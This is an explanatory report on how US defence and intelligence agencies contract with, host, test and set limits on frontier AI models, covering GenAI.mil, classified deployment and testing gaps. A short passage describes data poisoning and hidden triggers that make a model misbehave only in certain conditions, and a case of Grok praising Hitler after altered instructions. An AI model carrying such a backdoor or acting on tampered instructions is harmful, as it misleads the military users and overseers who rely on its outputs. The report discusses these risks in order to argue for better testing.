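# How US defence and national-security agencies work with frontier AI developers

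## The agencies, the companies and the gap between them

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Microsoft. The government owns none of them, but its military and intelligence agencies now use their models for work ranging from office paperwork to choosing targets for airstrikes. Agencies also test the models for dangerous abilities and try to help the companies keep foreign spies out. The companies have the models and the people who understand them, while the government has the threat intelligence, the secrets and the legal powers. This split is the public-private gap, and contracts, clearances and testing agreements give each side some access to what the other has.

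### How the state lost its head start

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has said it would "not be misplaced" to call AI's capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of a New York Times report from August 2026, quotes the remark and explains where the comparison fails. In the early Cold War only states had nuclear weapons, and the basic technology has changed little in eighty years. AI is built by private companies, which sell it widely and update many of the strongest models weekly. They find out what a model can do only after building it.

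For the atomic bomb, the US government hired the scientists, owned the factories and wrote the law that kept the designs secret. Cryptography began similarly. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, employed a large share of the country's experts, and codebreakers were among the first customers for electronic computers. Into the 1990s, the government controlled exports of strong encryption as it did munitions. As a developer or early customer, the government learned what a technology could do before almost anyone else and strongly influenced how that knowledge spread.

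AI developed differently, mostly for reasons of money. In October 2024 President Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, a directive to the security agencies. In it he acknowledged that the recent shift in AI had happened "mostly outside of Government" and attributed this to concentrated computing power and engineering skill, much of it in private hands, and to industry's growing willingness to invest. Technology companies already had data centres and engineers for their existing business, and ordinary customers now help pay for the models. There is also no separate military product that the state could have commissioned first, since a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can also look for one in an air-defence network.

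The shift to company leadership is a reversal only when compared with the Cold War. *Agile AI Partnerships*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes private industry leading before the Cold War, agencies such as DARPA and NASA leading during it, and companies leading again afterwards. This account is very broad, but it gives reason to doubt that government leadership is the natural state. It does seem new for a company to develop, without a military order, a product that officials regard as a potent cyberweapon.

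### Four asymmetries

The first asymmetry is in models and computing power. The clearest example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on their military use. The NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense, kept using Mythos on what officials called an "experimental" basis. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, senior NSA officials argued that losing it would make it far harder to find and patch holes in the Pentagon's own systems, and a recently departed official compared a shutdown to "unilateral disarmament". The agency evidently had no equivalent of its own.

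Pentagon officials reject the suggestion that they lag. They told the same reporters that they had replaced Anthropic's model in close to 100 per cent of the military systems that once used it, and that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. These officials have a reason to play down the damage, but if their figures are accurate, the government can switch suppliers quickly. It still needs a supplier, and somewhere secure to run what it buys. In June 2026 President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order a plan for advanced computing across the security agencies, including high-security AI facilities and a test range.

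Technical staff are scarce on the government's side as well. In his memorandum, Biden cited a "shortfall of AI-relevant talent within Government" and told agencies to use every hiring authority they had, including faster security clearances, to reduce it. Trump was still working on the problem less than two years later, when he told the government's personnel office in NSPM-11 to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a pool of outside experts agencies could call on when needed.

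The best-known moves between the two worlds have been from government to the companies, and have involved officials more than engineers. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Caroline Zier, formerly deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, now leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November 2026 the company hired Dan Driscoll, who had been Army secretary until that September. Vipers, in *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*, connected the hire to OpenAI's push for government contracts and influence over policy. Such hires teach a lab how the Pentagon works, but they don't ease the Pentagon's shortage of people who can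 examine a model's inner workings.

The government has the advantage in threat intelligence. A lab can watch its own servers and customers, but it cannot intercept a foreign spy service's messages. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, argues that labs face threats from foreign states that no company can handle alone. The experts ranked better sharing of threat information and incident reports second among the ten most important priorities, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to labs and governments, and they disclose that several recommendations could bring it business. They do not name information sharing as one of these, so the conflict of interest seems to bear less on this point than on, say,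 their call for auditing protocols.

AI companies lack access to some of the knowledge they need to test their models, for example about nuclear weapons. To test whether a model would help someone build a bomb, evaluators must know the correct answers, and much of that knowledge is classified. Biden therefore told the Energy Department to develop facilities that could test models against classified nuclear information. He also asked for the legal and technical means to move a company's model into those facilities quickly and securely, so the classified information would not have to leave them.

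The government also has legal authority on its side, but that authority is less orderly than one might expect. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up a voluntary scheme for showing some models to the government early. Under Section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model. Yet in the same month, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, the administration cut off foreign citizens' access to Anthropic's model, even for some engineers who had helped to develop it. It lifted the ban two weeks later without a public explanation. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that the first use of export controls on AI had been against an American company.

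The government can stop a company from serving whole classes of users overnight, and it can refuse to do business with a supplier. It has no routine licence with published conditions that a lab could meet in advance. A company can sue or decline to sell, but it has no comparable power over the government.

### Secrets, clearances and Impact Levels

Secrecy rules affect much of the exchange between the agencies and the companies. The United States classifies national-security information by the harm its disclosure could do: damage for "confidential" material, serious damage for "secret", and exceptionally grave damage for "top secret". Agencies add compartments, which are closed access lists for particular sources or programmes, so a person with a top secret clearance may still be unable to open a given file. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts information on the design of nuclear weapons in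 a separate legal category, Restricted Data.

A personnel clearance is the government's decision that it may trust a person with classified information up to a certain level. A company that wants to keep such information on its own premises also needs a facility clearance. Even with a clearance, the holder may see only the information needed for the job. As a rule, only US citizens can get a personnel clearance, which is a problem for AI developers. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House described American AI as resting "in substantial part" on scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs who had moved to the country. Some of the people best able to explain a model's odd behaviour may therefore be barred from seeing the classified work in which it occurred.

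The Pentagon sorts cloud computing environments in a similar way, by Impact Level. Level 2 is for information cleared for the public and other low-risk data, Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified data, Level 6 is for secret data, and Level 7 is for more highly classified data. An analyst cannot paste a secret report into an ordinary commercial chatbot, because the system it runs on is not approved to hold the report. The supplier has to install a separate copy of the model inside an approved environment, away from the public internet. Claude for Government, a version of Anthropic's model, reached classified networks in an adapted form of this kind. A separate copy does not update automatically with the public version, and its developer can see much less of how people use it.

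### What each agency wants from the labs

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) spreads AI tools through the Pentagon. It wants models that large numbers of staff can use, and it wants the labs to help adapt them to military work. That was the stated purpose of the July 2025 awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). By the end of August 2026, the office's general chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, offered models from three of the four companies (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

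In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, because Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) points out that the new name marks no technical milestone. She also found that the office's website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence. An anonymous source told her that several senior posts were empty. A company with a question about a military use of its model may struggle to find out whom to ask.

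Since August 2025, Stanley's office has reported to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Michael wants several suppliers and said in May 2026 that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely so heavily on one. He also expects the labs to prevent others from exploiting their models, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026).

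The NSA is a customer of the labs, using their models to search for weaknesses in American and foreign networks. Under Executive Order 14409, its director also decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, and the agency wants to see models before release to make that decision. Through its AI Security Center, it is also supposed to help the same companies protect their technology. A lab that gives the NSA's defenders access to its systems is therefore giving access to an organisation that also looks for ways to use such models in attacks.

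The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and runs no operations of its own. It seeks voluntary agreements with developers that let it test their models, ideally before public release.

The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories want models both to test and to use in research. They can test whether a model reveals dangerous nuclear knowledge, a task Biden assigned to the department because it has access to Restricted Data. Los Alamos National Laboratory said in January 2025 that it would apply OpenAI's models to national-security work, according to The Washington Times.

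The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber-defence agency, mainly wants to protect organisations that could never negotiate with a lab themselves. In Executive Order 14409, the White House told CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA also wants the labs' help in finding software flaws and getting patches out in a sensible order.

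The National Cyber Director, a White House official, does not buy models or run a laboratory. He wants a coherent process across agencies, and the others must consult him on the classified threshold and on a joint clearinghouse for software flaws. He needs AI developers to cooperate voluntarily with both.

The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, oversees the intelligence agencies and wants them to have the newest models from more than one vendor. Under NSPM-11, he must also prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI, information the labs would like to have. He also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created to coordinate federal work on AI and that includes Michael.

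Several of these bodies want much the same things from the same few companies, above all early access and details of their security. In NSPM-11 the White House told agencies to coordinate their approaches to industry "when practicable", which leaves each agency plenty of room to decide for itself.

### From Project Maven to the AI Action Plan

The companies were not always so willing. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, arguing that the company should stay out of the business of war. Google let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The programme continued without Google, and Palantir built the Maven Smart System that the Pentagon uses today.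 Stanley is a former chief of Project Maven.

The bans began to loosen in January 2024, when OpenAI rewrote its usage policy. The Washington Times later reported that the company had removed its prohibitions on both military work and weapons development. OpenAI did drop its blanket ban on military work, saying that some national-security uses fitted its mission, but it said at the time that its policy still did not allow customers to use its tools to harm people or develop weapons. By December 2024 OpenAI was working with Anduril, a defence company, on protecting American and allied forces from drones.

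Others followed within about a year. Anthropic made exceptions to its policy in mid-2024 so that selected government agencies could use its models for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In June 2025 Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's federal partnerships, argued that developing AI safely and responsibly "means we have to partner with government". The argument is convenient for a company seeking contracts, but that alone does not make it wrong. A lab that refused all such work would give up much of its chance to shape how the military uses the technology.

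In October 2024, while the companies were changing their rules, Biden issued a memorandum of nearly 40 pages setting rules for the government. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described it as easily the most comprehensive statement of its kind so far. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, the labs' main point of contact for voluntary safety testing. He told it to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release, covering cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's capacity to act harmfully on its own. The NSA and the Energy Department were also to build classified tests. Biden attached conditions on human rights, privacy and civil liberties to the government's own use of AI.

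The memorandum's standing then became uncertain. Biden had written it to carry out a section of his 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, as Engadget's *Trump executive order rescinds Biden's AI framework* reports. Revoking the order did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but on 5 June 2026 Trump rescinded it and replaced it with NSPM-11.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, between those two dates. It is a policy document with no legal force of its own. Breaking Defense counted about 19 recommended actions that named the Department of Defense and stressed that they were only recommendations. The plan called for the country to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces", as quoted by MeriTalk, while making sure that the military's use of it was secure and reliable. It also called for CAISI to evaluate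 frontier models for national-security risks together with the developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This continued part of what Biden had started, although the new administration had campaigned against his approach. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, singled out the section on evaluations for praise, but thought the plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency actions that followed.

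In June 2026, Trump issued two directives that shifted authority towards the security agencies. Executive Order 14409 gives the key decision to the NSA's director and a consulting role to NIST. It covers only cyber abilities, whereas Biden had also asked for biological, chemical and nuclear tests. In NSPM-11, Trump told the security agencies to adopt commercial models faster and to make sure that no supplier could switch off or alter a system on which troops depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

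NSPM-11 also requires agencies to respect the Constitution and privacy laws, and forbids unlawful surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, dismissed those assurances as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The disagreement is over whether existing law is enough of a limit. A promise to obey the law adds little where the law has not caught up with what a model can do, and some labs have tried to address this by adding conditions to their contracts.

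## How the Pentagon buys frontier models and puts them on classified networks

Before an analyst can ask a commercial model about a secret report, the Pentagon signs an agreement with the developer, a cloud company or software integrator installs a copy of the model in a protected environment, and a security official decides whether the military may run it there. Staff then have to work out which tasks the model is useful for. The signing gets most of the publicity, but installation and approval have usually taken much longer.

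### Buying by "other transaction"

The CDAO's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were "other transactions", which are legal agreements other than standard procurement contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes the prototype version as a flexible but binding way to pay for new technology without all the rules that apply to traditional contracts.

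Most of those rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs how agencies advertise, price and evaluate what they buy. A traditional defence contractor may also have to follow special government accounting standards, which few software companies do. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, lists the agreement as exempt from those standards and from the requirement to file a subcontracting plan. The two sides can negotiate terms that a standard contract would largely fix in advance, such as who owns what they develop. Losing bidders also have fewer grounds to protest.

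Congress wanted this route to attract firms that do not normally work for the military. A firm's size matters little, and OpenAI's record describes the company as a large business. Awards made this way can still be competed, and the same record lists OpenAI's as competed. It is hard to judge how much competition there was, because the record gives the number of bidders as "not applicable".

If an agency chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the law generally lets the agency move to a production deal without a new competition. This can save more time and paperwork, and it favours companies that already have prototype deals.

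The CDAO (2025) presented the awards as proof that defence purchasing could keep pace with new technology. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In them the companies agree to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. These terms look more like joint development than a purchase of software licences, which helps explain why the CDAO chose a research instrument.

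### A $200 million ceiling and a $2 million obligation

The contract documents value each agreement at up to $200 million, the same figure Anthropic used when it announced its award. This is a ceiling, the most the government may spend under the agreement. The Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists both the ceiling and the obligation, which is the amount the government had legally committed at the time of award: $1,999,998 per company, or one per cent of the ceiling. Across the four companies, the government had committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million.

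(The notice covers Anthropic, Google and a firm named AIQ Phase LLC, which is presumably xAI's contracting entity. OpenAI's award dates from June.)

OpenAI's total had hardly changed by the end of March 2026. HigherGov's copy of the record shows that the end date was extended by a year, to June 2027, and the potential value rose by one dollar, to $1,999,999. Yet the military's permitted use of OpenAI's models had expanded greatly. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that on 27 February OpenAI signed an amendment allowing the military to use its services across classified networks.

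The record does not capture everything the labs earn from the military. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson found a separate $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI trains the military's cyber command to use AI platforms. That is about 75 per cent more than the $2 million obligated under the "$200 million" deal. The Pentagon also pays separately for cloud hosting, and a lab's model may reach it inside an integrator's product, as Claude did. The $2 million therefore understates the whole relationship, though officials may never approach the $200 million limit.

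Even the full $200 million would be a small sum for the sellers. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that put Anthropic's projected yearly revenue at $19 billion in March 2026. Spread over two years, the contract would bring in $100 million a year, about half of one per cent of that. The Pentagon matters to a frontier lab mostly because of prestige, influence over military practice, and the government's power to hurt a company that displeases it.

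Outsiders have trouble tracking these purchases. Other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USASpending.gov, the main public database of federal spending, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Poulson reports that the older procurement database did list them, but that in February 2026 it began redirecting visitors to a site that requires an account.

Even the Pentagon can be unsure which version of a contract is final. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts. A government lawyer confirmed that one OpenAI document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and after some days said it was not the final text. The dispute concerned a clause about how rarely the model should refuse requests, which both OpenAI and the Pentagon deny agreeing to. They may well be right, but it is odd that the department needed days to establish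 which version of its own contract was in force, and then could not say when it would release the correct one.

### Hosting a model among secrets

All four companies had awards with the same ceiling, but in early March 2026 only Anthropic's models were in use on classified systems. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, attributes the lead to Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, which already had approval for classified work. Anthropic's rivals had no such partner to host their models. Under a 2024 deal, Palantir supplied the secure software platform and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud, according to German (2026) in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*.

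A host for classified work runs data centres that the government has already approved for secret information. Oracle, for example, says it has ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers, with environments that go up to top secret and special access programmes (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). A developer that puts its model there can rely on the host's guards, encryption and isolated networks, which it would otherwise have to build itself.

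The model then needs access to military information. Training it on all of an agency's files is the most obvious method, but a bad one. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German. A model trained on every compartment might reveal the contents of any of them to any user who asked cleverly enough.

Integrators therefore keep the secrets outside the model and use retrieval-augmented generation. They first convert the agency's documents into a library that can be searched by meaning as well as by keyword. When an analyst types a question, the system searches only the documents that this analyst is allowed to see. It then passes the question and the relevant passages to the model, which uses those passages to write an answer. Many systems then delete the exchange, and the model's weights never change. In German's example, an analyst who covers Iraq could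 ask about warships in the Persian Gulf but would get nothing on Chinese missiles, because the library available to her has no files on them.

Most of the people who explained this design to German sell parts of it. The design leaves at least one problem unsolved, because a model can combine harmless facts into a sensitive one. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports an example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, another vendor. Suppose a system can read maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans, each properly protected, and someone asks which units will be least ready for action over the next 60 days. The answer may be more secret than any of the documents, and an access list that checks each document separately would not catch this.

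### Eight companies and a faster approval

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to bring AI from seven companies onto its secret and top-secret networks, Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies were SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle soon joined as the eighth. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* describes the deals as moving several companies from preliminary arrangements into daily operations such as analysis and logistics. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* quotes the announcement as saying the tools are for "lawful operational use", a phrase that is disputed.

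The eight companies do different jobs. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing environments in which models run, while Nvidia supplies its Nemotron models. Reflection, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released a model. One of its backers is 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. There may be a good reason to sign up a promising company early, but the Reflection deal shows how little we can infer from an agreement about what is running on the network.

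Newer entrants said the military had cut the process of getting onto secret and top-secret systems from 18 months or longer to less than three months, according to a Reuters report in Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. If so, this matters more than the contracts, because a frontier model is several generations old after waiting 18 months for approval.

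The approval process that got faster centres on an authorisation to operate, in which an official reviews how a system protects its data and formally accepts the risk of running it. Reviewers look at encryption, user accounts, activity logs and known software flaws. They could save a great deal of time without lowering the standard. If a model goes into an Amazon or Microsoft environment that already has approval, they can accept the earlier findings about the host and examine only what is new. They could also review AI products first, or carry out steps at the same time that they used to do in sequence.

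Or they could ask for less evidence and accept more risk. The companies gave Reuters a duration but no list of steps, so the figure fits either explanation. It also comes from firms that benefit from the change and want to be seen as able to deliver quickly. I suspect that reusing existing hosts explains much of the time saved, since the May deals rely so heavily on cloud companies, but there isn't enough public evidence to be sure.

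Approval has not become fast everywhere. The Pentagon announced in early February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming to GenAI.mil, a portal that handles only unclassified work. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that staff got it on 31 August, "after months of security testing". The wait was nearly seven months, for a less sensitive environment than those in the Reuters report. Some of that time may have gone into building the military version. Even so, "under three months" seems to describe a good case more than a general rule.

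An authorisation also concerns only whether the system will leak information or let intruders in. A model could pass the review and still invent a source in an intelligence summary. Speeding up security reviews therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone dropped a test of the model's reliability, because the reviews may never have included one.

### GenAI.mil and daily work

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on it. Officials promised Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon afterwards, but the dispute with Anthropic stopped the addition of Claude. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok. All three products have clearance only up to Impact Level 5, according to Vincent. (Edwards had written in May that xAI's product was already on the platform,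 which probably reflects an announcement rather than working access.)

The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users after five months and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, a senior official said the platform had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The earlier figures seem to include everyone who had ever logged in, so the weekly figure would be a considerable increase.

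Logins are weak evidence of usefulness, however, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched the platform with a message telling every member of the department to log in and start using it immediately. Edwards reports that users had entered "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. Divided among 1.3 million people, that is between 15 and 75 prompts each, or a few a week at most. Many people presumably tried it once or twice and stopped. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) gives a figure that may be more informative, although it depends on how much use officials think makes someone a power user.

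Much of the work is mundane. ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy tasks in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and Vincent mentions travel forms as an example. Some units have built agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out several steps on their own. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI task force, said in November 2026 that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. He said another had cut the time for a World Cup incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. He was describing his own team's successes and gave no error rates. Still, his team's method of sitting with a unit and learning the task before building the tool sounds sensible.

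The US military used Claude on classified networks through Palantir's Maven system during the war with Iran and, TechSpot reports, in the operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Few details are public, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the model found targets, summarised messages or drafted slides.

### How the Pentagon tests what it buys

When the CDAO made the 2025 awards, reporters asked whether anyone had checked the models first. A defence official replied that the department would assess "opportunities and risks" during the prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices", but would not elaborate, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. Testing during a prototype is defensible, since prototypes are meant for learning, but it means the checks start after the government has picked its suppliers.

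Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, was sympathetic to the project but unimpressed by the answer. He thought officials should simply have said they would work with the companies on testing. In his view, confidence in a model for operational use has to come from both the developer's results and the government's ability to run its own tests. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, which would let the government examine a model far more closely than it can by typing questions. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three companies did not respond.

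Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher. She argued that proper evaluation takes much longer than the awards did, and that the models would probably fail the military's standards for critical systems. She pointed to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in the 1980s to assess independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had just cut the office's size by half. The office concentrates on large weapons programmes, so it might never have looked at a $2 million software prototype. But if models become part of targeting systems, the Pentagon will want the office to test them, and the office now has fewer testers.

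Khlaaf worries, among other things, that an adversary could plant false material in the public data from which a model learns, or hide a trigger that makes the model misbehave only in certain circumstances. Ordinary tests might never activate the trigger. Developers can also change a model's behaviour. In 2025 xAI altered the standing instructions for Grok, and the model then praised Hitler. That failure was public and absurd, and users noticed it at once, but a slight bias in how a model ranks threats would be much harder to spot.

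She also expects small errors to build up, because an administrative document can feed into an operational decision. This is plausible, though she offers no measured case from the military. Poulson recounts a related case from the war with Iran, in which a missile strike killed children at an elementary school in Minab. CNN concluded that an outdated intelligence entry, which classified the school as a military target, was at least partly to blame. Maven, which used Claude, was the targeting system in that campaign, but Poulson's account does not show that the language model contributed to the mistake. The account does suggest that testing a model by itself is not enough, because the target can be wrong even when the model accurately retrieves a record, if that record is out of date.

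The contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before AI is used in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The directive probably doesn't cover an assistant that summarises intelligence for a human planner, even if the planner rarely disagrees with the summary.

The 2025 contracts also required the labs to hold "risk forecasting" exercises, in which they would warn the Pentagon about dangers in their next models. The reason given in the documents, which The Intercept quotes, is that the labs know best what is coming. Khlaaf finds this dubious, and she has a point, since a supplier has little reason to talk a customer out of its next product. The government should still ask the labs about risks, but the exercises should supplement independent tests rather than replace them.

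The Federation of American Scientists makes a more systematic proposal in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, which lets buyers compare models and check whether a new version is worse than the old one. According to the memo, the Pentagon has no standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI and has relied on pilot projects, such as one with the company Scale AI that began in 2024.

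The memo would require vendors' models to complete benchmarks before a contract is awarded, with the results available to the officials choosing between them. A CDAO team would attack the models to find weaknesses. Testing would continue after deployment, and a central repository would store the scores so that commands could learn from each other's failures. The tests would use military tasks, such as identifying objects in satellite images or handling deliberately corrupted data. The memo proposes an extra $10 million for this work, which is very little by Pentagon standards.

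It also wants tests of people and models working together. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, test pilots could override an AI flying in air combat, and they often did so too early because its tactics were unfamiliar. With chatbots, the more common danger may be that tired staff accept a fluent answer without checking it. Testing the software alone would miss both problems because they arise from how people work with it.

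The plan has two weaknesses. It gives the testing to the CDAO, whose mission is to speed up adoption, so the same office would promote the models and evaluate them. It also doesn't specify how often to retest, even though developers frequently update their public models. This may be easier to fix on classified networks. The copies there do not update automatically, so the Pentagon could require new test scores before installing each new version. This seems to me the cheapest of the available fixes and the hardest to object to.

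### The case for speed, and the risk of dependence

Pentagon officials think delay is the greater danger. One told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" to field tools faster than adversaries can adapt. According to Graham, Stanley, the head of the CDAO, answered calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". These arguments are general enough to justify almost any shortcut, and they depend on the assumption that a tool that arrives early also works.

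Shanahan was sure in 2025 that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial models against the rules. If he is right, slow approval pushes staff towards personal accounts on ordinary servers, where nobody controls the data and nobody in the department can see what they ask. An imperfect approved tool can be safer than a ban that people ignore. This is a good argument for GenAI.mil, where the typical task is a memo or a travel claim. It is much weaker for classified targeting, where few people could use a private chatbot as a substitute and a mistake can kill someone.

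Buying quickly can also leave the buyer stuck with whatever it adopted first, a problem known as vendor lock-in. The Pentagon had this problem with Claude. Staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they thought better than the alternatives, even after being ordered to remove them within six months. Officials now say they are building an architecture that prevents lock-in, and the list of eight suppliers is part of that effort.

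Switching models may turn out to be easier than switching what staff have built around them. GenAI.mil users had set up hundreds of thousands of agents by May 2026, and an agent tuned to one model's behaviour may need rework on another. ChatGPT Mil lets staff build "custom GPTs", which are OpenAI's own format. Low introductory prices can also make switching harder. In August 2025 the GSA (2025), the government's central purchasing agency, announced Gemini for Government at "deeply discounted prices". A discount saves public money now, but an agency may have arranged its work around the product by the time the discount ends.

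Cloud hosting is even harder to replace. In January 2026, the Air Force ordered Google cloud services worth up to $7.6 million through a contract that let several companies compete. The order drew one bid, according to HigherGov. A single small order proves little, but it does show that a list of approved suppliers does not guarantee a choice between them. If the Pentagon can swap models freely but only a few companies can host them at the secret level, it will depend on those cloud companies instead of the labs.

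Open models would partly reduce the Pentagon's dependence on developers, which is one reason for including Nvidia and Reflection. The Pentagon could hold the weights itself, inspect and modify them, and keep running the model whatever the developer later decides. This would give it the access that Shanahan asked about. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that openness improves security, though Nvidia would also sell many more chips if open models were widely adopted. But an adversary can download the same weights and search them for weaknesses. The Pentagon would also need engineers to maintain such a model, and it is already short of them.

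## Who decides what the military may use a model for

Congress and the developer can both limit what Pentagon staff use a model for, even when it runs on the Pentagon's own network. Congress can set limits in law, and the Pentagon can set its own in military policy. The Pentagon and the developer can also write limits into their contract, and the developer can put them in its usage policy or train the model to refuse certain requests. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether a company's limits could be stricter than the law.

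### Four places for a limit

A statute is the firmest limit, because only Congress can change it. Courts, inspectors general and congressional committees can look into a suspected violation, but they have to learn of it first, which is hard when the work is classified. Military policy is easier to change. The Pentagon wrote the main policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, and can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

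Both sides must agree to change a contract. Both know the terms, but outsiders usually cannot read them. The military sees nearly all of the model's use, so the developer may never learn of a breach. If it does, its main remedy is to end the contract.

The developer writes its usage policy alone and can change it overnight, but the policy applies only to customers who accept it. TechRadar, citing several OpenAI employees, reports that in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use, the Pentagon had access to the company's models through Microsoft, which held a licence to the technology and did not apply the same policy.

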